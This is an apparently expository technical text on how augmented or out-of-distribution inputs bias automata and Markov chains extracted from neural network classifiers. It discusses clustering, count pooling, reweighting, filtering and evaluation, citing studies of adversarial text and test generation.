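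A grouped model of a weakly lumpable chain can fit natural data perfectly, yet its estimated transition probabilities can change when a researcher adds inputs. In another of Michel and Siegle's examples, states 2 and 3 form a group. State 3 moves to state 1 with probability 4/9, and state 2 never does. If a quarter of the group's visits are to state 2 and the rest are to state 3, the group moves to state 1 with probability 1/3. The chain preserves these proportions from step to step, so a grouped model with that probability is exactly right. If the researcher added an equal number of visits, all to state 2, the estimate would halve to 1/6.

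An extracted model may work on natural text only because such text produces the concrete states in stable proportions. High agreement on natural test sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's transition weights would remain accurate on different inputs.

The best evidence on how often real clusters contain only equivalent states comes from regular languages, the formal languages that finite automata can recognise. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on 59 of these languages and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. They knew the correct automaton for each language, so they could check whether all the vectors in a cluster corresponded to the same true state. When they used k-means with eight times as many clusters as true states, every cluster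 passed this check in 58% of the networks.

Most of the other clusterings were nearly pure. Muškardin and colleagues score each clustering from 0 (every cluster is pure) to 1 (every cluster mixes all the true states equally). The average was 0.018, and the worst was 0.67. In a language with 12 states, a cluster split 90 to 10 between two of them would score 0.13. Another clustering method produced pure clusterings more often, but it sometimes found 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 vectors, so it hardly grouped anything.

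Rows can change even when the clusters are pure. If there are more clusters than true states, two equivalent vectors can move to different clusters that represent the same true state. Added data would change how the row's weight is split between those clusters, but this should have little effect on predictions. Natural language has no known correct automaton to check against, but the row for "health" in Zhang and colleagues' news automaton has more than one destination, so at least that row could shift.

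### The same bias in molecular simulation

Researchers who simulate molecules have studied this problem in more detail. They group a molecule's possible shapes into states and count transitions over many short simulations, which often start from unnatural proportions of shapes. Nüske, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations*, derive the resulting error in each transition probability. In simplified notation, it is

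$$T_{\text{sim}}(i,j) - T_{\text{nat}}(i,j) = \sum_{m \ge 2} \lambda_m\, c_{jm}\left(\bar\psi_{im}^{\,\text{sim}} - \bar\psi_{im}^{\,\text{nat}}\right).$$

Each $m$ stands for one of the patterns in which the influence of the molecule's starting shape gradually fades. The factor $\lambda_m$ is the share of the pattern that remains after one counted transition, and $c_{jm}$ measures how strongly the pattern is linked to state $j$. The bracket compares the pattern's average value within state $i$ in the simulations with its natural average. The error is zero if the simulations visit the shapes within each state in natural proportions, or if the pattern has the same value for every shape in the state.

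Finer states therefore reduce the bias. Nüske and colleagues calculated the expected estimates from 2,000-step simulations of a simple two-sided system, with 90% of the simulations starting on one side. The estimated share of time on each side was badly wrong with two states and a short interval between counted observations. As the interval increased, the estimate approached the correct value much faster with five states than with two. For text, however, finer states would leave more rows empty.

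They also found that starting from natural proportions within a state removes the bias only if the researcher counts a single transition from each start, because later transitions in a longer simulation no longer begin from natural proportions. Altered sentences have a similar problem, because most of their words come after a change.

Nüske and colleagues developed a correction that uses counts of two successive transitions. It worked on model systems and on simulations of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule. The correction assumes that the process settles into one long-run distribution and is statistically the same forwards and backwards. A text classifier that restarts with every sentence does not meet these assumptions, so the correction would not apply directly.

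### Why chains that ignore tokens shift more

A Markov chain that ignores tokens averages over the words as well as the concrete states. If $q_i(\sigma)$ is the share of steps out of state $i$ on which the network reads token $\sigma$, the chain's transition probability is

$$P(i,j) = \sum_\sigma q_i(\sigma)\, E_\sigma(i,j).$$

Changing the mix of words changes the chain even if each word's own row of transition probabilities stays the same. In the film classifier from the first section, a chain fitted to equal numbers of "great" and "awful" is equally likely to move to the positive or the negative state. If natural text has 50 readings of each word, adding 20 of "great" and 80 of "awful" lowers the probability of moving to the positive state from 0.5 to 0.35.

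Altering sentences always changes the mix of words. Under Wei and colleagues' 2023 rule, the unknown-word token makes up 12% of the altered text, although it never occurs in the original. In a chain built from equal amounts of original and altered text, 6% of all steps would be responses to that token.

Inputs designed to trigger rare transitions can cause larger shifts. Suppose a network left a state 10,000 times in training and made a certain rare transition 10 of those times (0.1%). If targeted inputs add 1,000 departures, 200 of which make that transition, its estimated probability rises to 1.9%. The transition was worth discovering, but the new figure is a poor estimate of how common it is. Du and colleagues avoid this in DeepStellar by building the chain from training data alone, so the images they generate never affect its probabilities.

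Choosing different data for different tasks has the same effect. *LUNA* builds each chain from data specific to the property being assessed, so two chains for the same language model can differ. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* advises researchers whose fitted chain fails its tests to divide the agent's traces into segments before pooling counts. The same precaution would make sense for runs on ordinary and altered tasks.

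### Refitting moves the states themselves

In the example with $s_1$ and $s_2$, the abstract states were fixed. But Wei and colleagues run k-means on the outputs from the augmented data, so the added sentences also affect the boundaries between states.

Adding inputs can change which state the old vectors are assigned to. Suppose that, before any inputs are added, a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.1 after 100 prefixes, 0.45 after 10 others and 0.9 after another 100. With two clusters, k-means places the centres at about 0.13 and 0.90. The boundary is halfway between them, at 0.52, so the ten outputs of 0.45 belong to the negative state.

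Now suppose added sentences produce 100 outputs of 0.6. Starting from the old centres, k-means converges to centres of 0.10 and about 0.74, with the boundary at 0.42. The ten outputs of 0.45 now belong to the positive state, so every natural transition into or out of them changes its label. This can alter a row that none of the added sentences used.

The new centres also affect the automaton's scores. A natural sentence that ends in the positive state now scores 0.74, although the network gives most such sentences 0.9. Distance-weighted filling uses the distances between centres, so the values it fills in for rows that are still missing can change too.

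Added inputs can also shift a grid's boundaries. DeepStellar divides the range between the lowest and highest recorded values in each direction into equal intervals. If the values run from 0 to 10 and there are five intervals, the boundaries are at 2, 4, 6 and 8. A single added value of 12 would move them to 2.4, 4.8, 7.2 and 9.6, and an old vector at 4.5 would fall into a different cell. Keeping the original boundaries and adding cells beyond them prevents this.

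Refitting the clusters makes it hard to compare models before and after augmentation, because "state 7" may no longer refer to the same cluster. The number of missing rows is not directly comparable either. Even without new data, k-means can give different clusters from different random starting points, so a researcher who wants to measure the effect of added inputs should first check how much the states vary between repeated fits to the original data.

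### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to fit the states on the original data and then freeze them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* does this in its transformer experiments, fitting clusters on 480 sequences and counting transitions on separate ones. Both sets came from the same artificial process, so the experiments do not show whether freezing helps when the added inputs are unusual. A drawback is that k-means assigns every new vector to the nearest old centre, however far away, so new behaviour can end up in a state that describes it badly.

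Freezing the states does not determine how to combine the counts. The table shows the results of several methods on the 90/10 example and on a version where the row is missing because the token never occurs in that state in natural text.

| Method | Probability of B in the known row | Probability of B if the row was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all counts | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Use added data only for empty rows | 0.90 | 0.30 |
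| Limit added data to the weight of 10 observations | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Reweight added data to natural proportions | 0.90 | 0.90, if the proportions are available from other words |

Using added data only for empty rows leaves the known rows unchanged, but it counts a row with one natural observation as known. That row would keep a probability of 1 for a single destination even if hundreds of added observations showed others. Limiting the added data to the weight of 10 observations is a compromise. It moves the row with 100 natural observations from 0.90 to 0.85, but it would move a row with a single natural observation of B from 1 to 0.36. The researcher has to choose the limit, and setting it too high brings back the original problem.

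All these methods except pooling require separate counts for natural and added inputs. This takes little extra storage, because reading a token adds at most one new entry. Separate counts also make it possible to see which rows differ between the two sources, which is impossible after pooling.

Reweighting multiplies each added observation by its concrete state's share of visits in the natural data, divided by that state's share in the added data. In the example, each visit to $s_1$ gets a weight of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each visit to $s_2$ gets 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. The 30 visits to $s_1$ then count as 90 and the 70 visits to $s_2$ as 10, which restores the natural row of 0.9 and 0.1.

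However, anyone who knows these natural shares from readings of the same token already has the natural row. Reweighting is more useful for a missing row, where the researcher can estimate the shares from natural visits before other words. This assumes that the missing word would follow $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same proportions as those words do, which may be wrong because, for instance, "touchdown" probably follows a different mix of prefixes from "of".

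Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, commonly estimated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, the 100 reweighted observations are equivalent to only about 37 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot restore a concrete state that the added inputs never reach. In real networks, an exact vector seldom recurs across different texts, so the researcher would have to estimate the shares for small regions within each abstract state.

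A simpler way to fill a missing row is to sample saved vectors at random from the natural visits to that state, query the row from them, and count only that transition. This keeps the proportions natural without reweighting, but makes the same assumption about other words.

Natural proportions are not always the right target. A researcher who wants to know how a classifier responds to disguised insults should weight the rows by how often such text visits each concrete state. With separate counts for natural and disguised text, the researcher can build both models from the same runs.

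Nobody appears to have published a test of separate counts, empty-row filling or reweighting for automata extracted from neural networks. The case for these methods rests on the weighted average and on results from Markov chains and molecular simulation. Wei and colleagues tested extraction only with refitted clusters and a single set of counts. Agreement with the network rose by two to five points, but this gain combines the effects of newly filled rows, changes to known rows and moved states.

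Four extractions could separate these effects. The first would use only the original data. The second would keep the same states and add observations only to empty rows, the third would keep those states but pool all the counts, and the fourth would pool the counts and refit the states. If agreement on natural titles were lower in the third than in the second, the altered titles would be distorting known rows. Higher agreement would mean that the extra observations improved thinly observed rows more than they harmed the others.

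## When added inputs fall outside what the model was trained on

A transition seen only on generated inputs is one the network really made, but it may never occur in use if nobody sends the network inputs of that kind. An input is called out-of-distribution if it is unlike the network's training data. The network still computes a next state for such an input, but its training gives no reason to expect a sensible response.

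If none of the 205,927 words in the news titles needed a particular missing row, a researcher can be 95% confident that similar titles need it less than once in about 69,000 words, or 6,700 titles. But the news automaton has around 730,000 missing rows, and by the rough estimate given earlier, about three words in a ten-word title need one of them. Generated inputs are therefore useful mainly when they fill rows that new titles will need.

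Nobody appears to have measured how adding inputs unlike the training data affects extracted automata. The evidence on how networks treat unnatural inputs is indirect, since it comes from research on adversarial text, explanation methods and test generation.

### Replacements that reverse the meaning

Wei and colleagues require altered sentences to be reasonable, clear and suited to the original task. They consider a word's five nearest neighbours similar enough to keep the meaning, but they give no figures to support this.

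A substitution that reverses a sentence's meaning does not make the new word's transition wrong, but it can affect the transitions recorded for later words. If "awesome" replaces "awful" in "the food was awful and I will never return", the network processes "never return" from a strongly positive state. People rarely write such a sentence, so the rows it fills for "never" and "return" may seldom be needed.

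Such reversals are common in text from automatic test generators. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, had people check test sentences from four generators and found that 44% were false alarms, in which the expected label no longer suited the altered text. One generator changed a "frustrating patchwork" to a "sparkling patchwork". Another replaced "charged" with "indicted" in a question about charging an iPhone, where the two words are not synonyms. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that a word can also fit its context without preserving the meaning.

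The damage depends heavily on how the replacements are chosen. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge reviews altered by nine word-replacement methods. Each altered review had fooled a sentiment classifier. The table shows how often people still gave the review its original label. Guessing would match that label 50% of the time.

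| Source of replacements | Methods | Original label kept |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that fills in blanks | BAE, CLARE, BERTAttack | 55.4%, 55.4%, 71.1% |
| Dictionary or knowledge base | PSO, PWWS | 63.5%, 74.8% |
| Nearby word vectors | FGA, TextFooler, Kuleshov, IGA | 84.2%, 85.9%, 86.8%, 87.5% |
| None (unaltered reviews) | – | 88.8% |

Overall, people disagreed with the labels of 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of this disagreement.

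The four methods based on word vectors did almost as well as unaltered text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had similarly reported that people's labels for the original and altered versions agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs, with 100 altered examples of each. These results are encouraging for Wei and colleagues' method, which also uses nearby vectors, but the four methods use vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart. Ordinary word vectors often place "good" close to "bad" because the two words appear in similar contexts, and Wei and colleagues do not say which vectors they used.

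An altered review can keep its label but sound unnatural. Participants identified 60% of the altered reviews as computer-altered and picked out 52% of the changed words. The altered news titles may sound worse, because Wei and colleagues replace 40% of the words on average, while adversarial methods usually try to change as few as possible. However, Wei and colleagues do not choose replacements to fool the network.

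### A token the network never learned

A network learns a vector for each token and adjusts it only when that token appears in training. If the unknown-word token never appears, its vector stays close to its random starting value. The network's response to the token then depends partly on chance, so a second network trained on the same data could respond differently.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes the same problem in methods that explain a prediction by hiding words. Its hypothetical example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words but never sees the mask token that later replaces them. Since the training data can't determine the classifier's prediction for the mask, that prediction must depend largely on the network's initial weights and training settings.

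In their experiment, the choice of stand-in affected accuracy. For each of two tasks, they trained ten copies each of the transformers BERT and RoBERTa. They then hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in test sentences, hiding the same words in five different ways. For BERT on film reviews, replacing the words with vectors of zeros gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than replacing them with the mask token. Both methods remove the same words, so the difference must come from how the network handles the stand-in.

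An input can also lower accuracy without being less familiar to the model. Averaging predictions over plausible words from a language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method, possibly because those words were familiar but misleading.

A single unlearned token can have a large effect in an extracted automaton, because the automaton uses that token's transition matrix for every new word. If the matrix reflects a random vector, adding more altered sentences will only make the estimate of an arbitrary response more precise.

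A researcher can check the training procedure to see whether the network learned a response to the unknown-word token. Many text classifiers replace rare words with this token during training, and so learn a response to it. If there is no record of the training, the researcher can train a few copies from different random starting points and compare how the token changes their label probabilities. If the copies respond similarly to ordinary words but differently to the token, the token's matrix is weak evidence of how the network handles real unknown words.

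### Confident answers to meaningless inputs

A network's uncertainty can fail to reveal unnatural inputs, because the network may be confident on them too. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important to a network's prediction, and stopped before the prediction changed. One question-answering network received the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" along with a passage containing the answer. It gave the same correct answer when the question was reduced to the word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

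Feng and colleagues applied the procedure to three tasks and found that one or two words were often enough to keep the prediction unchanged. The networks' confidence stayed close to its original level, but people did much worse on the shortened inputs. On questions about a passage, the human score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. On questions about a picture, human accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. People asked to choose between these shortened inputs and others cut at random to the same length chose each nearly equally often.

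During extraction, a meaningless input can therefore reach an abstract state labelled "almost certainly health", just as a real title can. The state's label does not show that the transition came from a meaningless input.

Short fragments also occur in ordinary extraction, because the researcher records an output after every word. A classifier usually learns to predict a label only at the end of a title, so its output after "recipes for" may be unreliable. The network still makes this transition in normal use, whenever someone sends a title that begins with those words. A fragment such as "did" matters for normal use only if users send it or real inputs begin with it.

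### Searching for coverage can make inputs less natural

Coverage-guided mutation keeps an altered input if it increases coverage, even if no one would send that input. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates. They modified two standard attack algorithms to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 sets of 100 images.

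They then compared coverage with automatic scores of how realistic the images were. Of 64 correlations, only one showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images, while 44 were in the opposite direction. Higher coverage did not reliably expose more errors either. As they put more weight on coverage, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%.

These results concern neurons in image networks, so they do not show that searching for new transitions has the same effect. The method behind them also pushes all the neurons in a layer towards similar activity, which is itself unusual. There is still reason to expect some conflict, because ordinary inputs trigger the common transitions first, so a search that rewards only new ones will increasingly favour odd inputs. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found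 that when a coverage measure divides a network's behaviour finely, adversarial examples occur throughout the resulting space, while natural samples are very sparse.

A generated input can also be natural without keeping its label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people judge images from five generators. One generator, Sinvad, started from house numbers showing the digit 5. People recognised 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. This is a serious failure for testing, because the expected answer is wrong, but it does not matter for extraction, where a realistic picture of a 1 is still a good input.

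Replacing a single word can make a sentence much less likely under a language model. In *RNN-Test*, Guo and colleagues changed one word in each of 25 sentences, for example turning "no it was n't black Monday" into "no it was n't black $", and gave the changed sentences to a recurrent language model. Random replacements raised the model's perplexity across the sentences from 150 to 230, and replacements chosen by guided search raised it to 285.

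### When unusual inputs are the right ones

Whether an unnatural input belongs in the extraction data depends on what the automaton is for. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that a user sends input $w$. An automaton that describes normal use should have high agreement weighted by these probabilities:

$$\sum_w P(w)\cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{automaton and network give } w \text{ the same label}\}.$$

An input with $P(w) = 0$ adds nothing to this sum. But to prove a property of the network for every possible input, the researcher needs the automaton to match the network on that input too.

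Weiss and colleagues' email classifier made no errors on its test strings but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A model of the network's behavior on typical inputs could omit this fault and still agree with the network almost perfectly on those inputs. For someone relying on the network to reject invalid addresses, the fault is probably the extraction's most important finding.

Finding a fault also requires less information than describing how people use the network. Running "25.net" through the network once proves that the fault exists, even if the researcher does not know how often users would type it. The transition's frequency matters only for using the automaton to predict typical behaviour or deciding which fault to fix first.

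Attackers choose their own inputs, so security testing should include inputs that ordinary users never send. Riccio and Tonella argue that tiny changes to individual pixels in an image are more relevant to security than to normal operation, because cameras seldom produce them. Strange text is more likely to occur by accident because, as Guo and colleagues point out, people mistype. One of the altered inputs for their spelling corrector contained "otean" instead of "ocean", which a user could easily type.

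### Retraining produces a different network

Training the network on the altered inputs would bring them into distribution, but it would also change the network's weights, and the researcher set out to describe the network with its original weights. Hase and colleagues make the same point about explanations, arguing that a model with the altered input in its training data would be a different model.

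The difference can be large even when accuracy hardly changes. Feng and colleagues trained their networks further to make uncertain predictions on the shortened inputs, then repeated the word-removal procedure.

| Task | Accuracy before → after | Words needed to keep the prediction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 77.4% → 78.0% | 2.3 → 5.0 |
| Relation between two sentences | 85.7% → 85.7% | 1.5 → 2.2 |
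| Questions about a picture | 61.6% → 61.5% | 2.3 → 2.9 |

The network has almost the same accuracy before and after the extra training, but it behaves quite differently on short fragments. An automaton follows these fragments from one word to the next, so one extracted after the extra training could describe the original network poorly.

Hase and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained transformers on both normal sentences and sentences with most of the words hidden. Accuracy on normal sentences fell by only 0.7 points on average over six data sets. Accuracy on sentences with hidden words rose by up to 22.9 points, and one standard score for explanations changed by as much as 24 points.

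Retraining can also change behaviour on ordinary text. In *RNN-Test*, Guo and colleagues added 82.5 KB of altered text to a 5.1 MB training set, an increase of 1.6%. The language model's test perplexity, averaged over five training runs, fell from 117.5 to 102.8, so it gave the correct next word about 14% more probability on a typical step. Any automaton extracted before the retraining would have the wrong transition probabilities for the improved model.

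Retraining makes sense if the retrained network is the one people will use. The researcher then has to extract a new automaton from it, including new abstract states, because retraining changes the internal vectors.

### Filtering out implausible sentences

If the automaton is meant to describe normal use, the researcher can discard unlikely sentences before running them. AEON scores how natural a sentence is by hiding each word in turn and asking a language model for the probability of the hidden word. If these probabilities are $q_1, \ldots, q_n$, the score is

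$$\phi \cdot \min_t q_t + (1-\phi)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} q_t,$$

where $\phi$ sets how much the least likely word counts. Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.002. With $\phi = 0.5$, the score is about 0.15. If the last probability were 0.2, the score would be about 0.28. The minimum matters because one absurd word can otherwise disappear in the average.

The filter is far from reliable. Huang and colleagues tested how well its scores separate good sentences from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AEON's naturalness score reached 0.63, and a separate score for preserved meaning, which compares the words around each change, reached 0.74.

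A likelihood filter also works against the purpose of augmentation. Rare words have low probabilities even in good sentences, so the filter would tend to remove the words for which the automaton lacks data. To avoid this, the researcher can divide a word's probability in context by its overall frequency. A word that makes up 0.001% of all text but has a probability of 0.1% in a particular gap is 100 times as likely there as usual, so the researcher should keep it.

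Automatic filters for images have similar weaknesses. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested accept an image if a second network, trained on the original data, can reconstruct it accurately. Their results matched human judgments 78% of the time overall, but only 11% and 16% of the time on digits altered by one generator, DeepXplore. Such filters can reject a valid image because its style is unfamiliar. These two rejected many digits that people could read easily, apparently because the backgrounds were no longer completely black.

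People are better judges, but 20,000 altered titles are too many to read. A random sample is enough to decide whether the method of alteration is acceptable. If judges reject 60 of 200 sampled titles, the true share of bad ones is probably between 24% and 36%. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people asked whether two sentences are similar may say yes just because only a few words differ, and recommends asking directly whether the change preserved the meaning. For extraction, it would be better to ask whether someone could plausibly write the sentence, since a title with a new meaning can still be a good title.

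### Marking the added rows and testing them separately

Filtering is never perfect, so the researcher should also mark the rows that are supported only by added inputs. Keeping separate counts for original and added inputs makes these rows easy to find.

These marks show how much a prediction depends on generated text. Let $v_{t-1}(i)$ be the automaton's weight on state $i$ just before word $w_t$, and let $G(w_t)$ be the states whose row for that word comes only from added inputs. For a sentence of $n$ words, the average dependence is

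$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\;\sum_{i \in G(w_t)} v_{t-1}(i).$$

If the state weights before a word are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second state's row comes from added inputs, that step contributes 0.3 to the sentence's score. A sentence that scores zero doesn't test any of the added rows, so agreement on it isn't evidence that they are right.

Wei and colleagues measured agreement only on each data set's own test sentences. That is the right test for normal use, but it doesn't show how well the automaton describes the network on altered text. Combining natural and altered text in one test set would hide the difference in agreement between them. Suppose one automaton agrees with the network on 84% of natural titles and 60% of altered ones, and another on 80% and 76%. The second scores higher on an equal mixture, 78% to 72%, but the first is the better model of normal use. The altered test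 titles should come from originals that the researcher did not use for extraction, or the test will contain near-copies of sentences the automaton was built from.

The most direct way to check whether the added inputs were worth running is to use new natural text. The researcher can take titles that were not used in the extraction, list the rows they need that the original data lacks, and count how many of those the added inputs filled. If 1,000 new titles need 2,500 such rows and the added inputs filled 500 of them, the added inputs covered a fifth of the missing rows. Running the new titles through the network then shows whether it makes the same transitions in those 500 rows as it did on the altered text.
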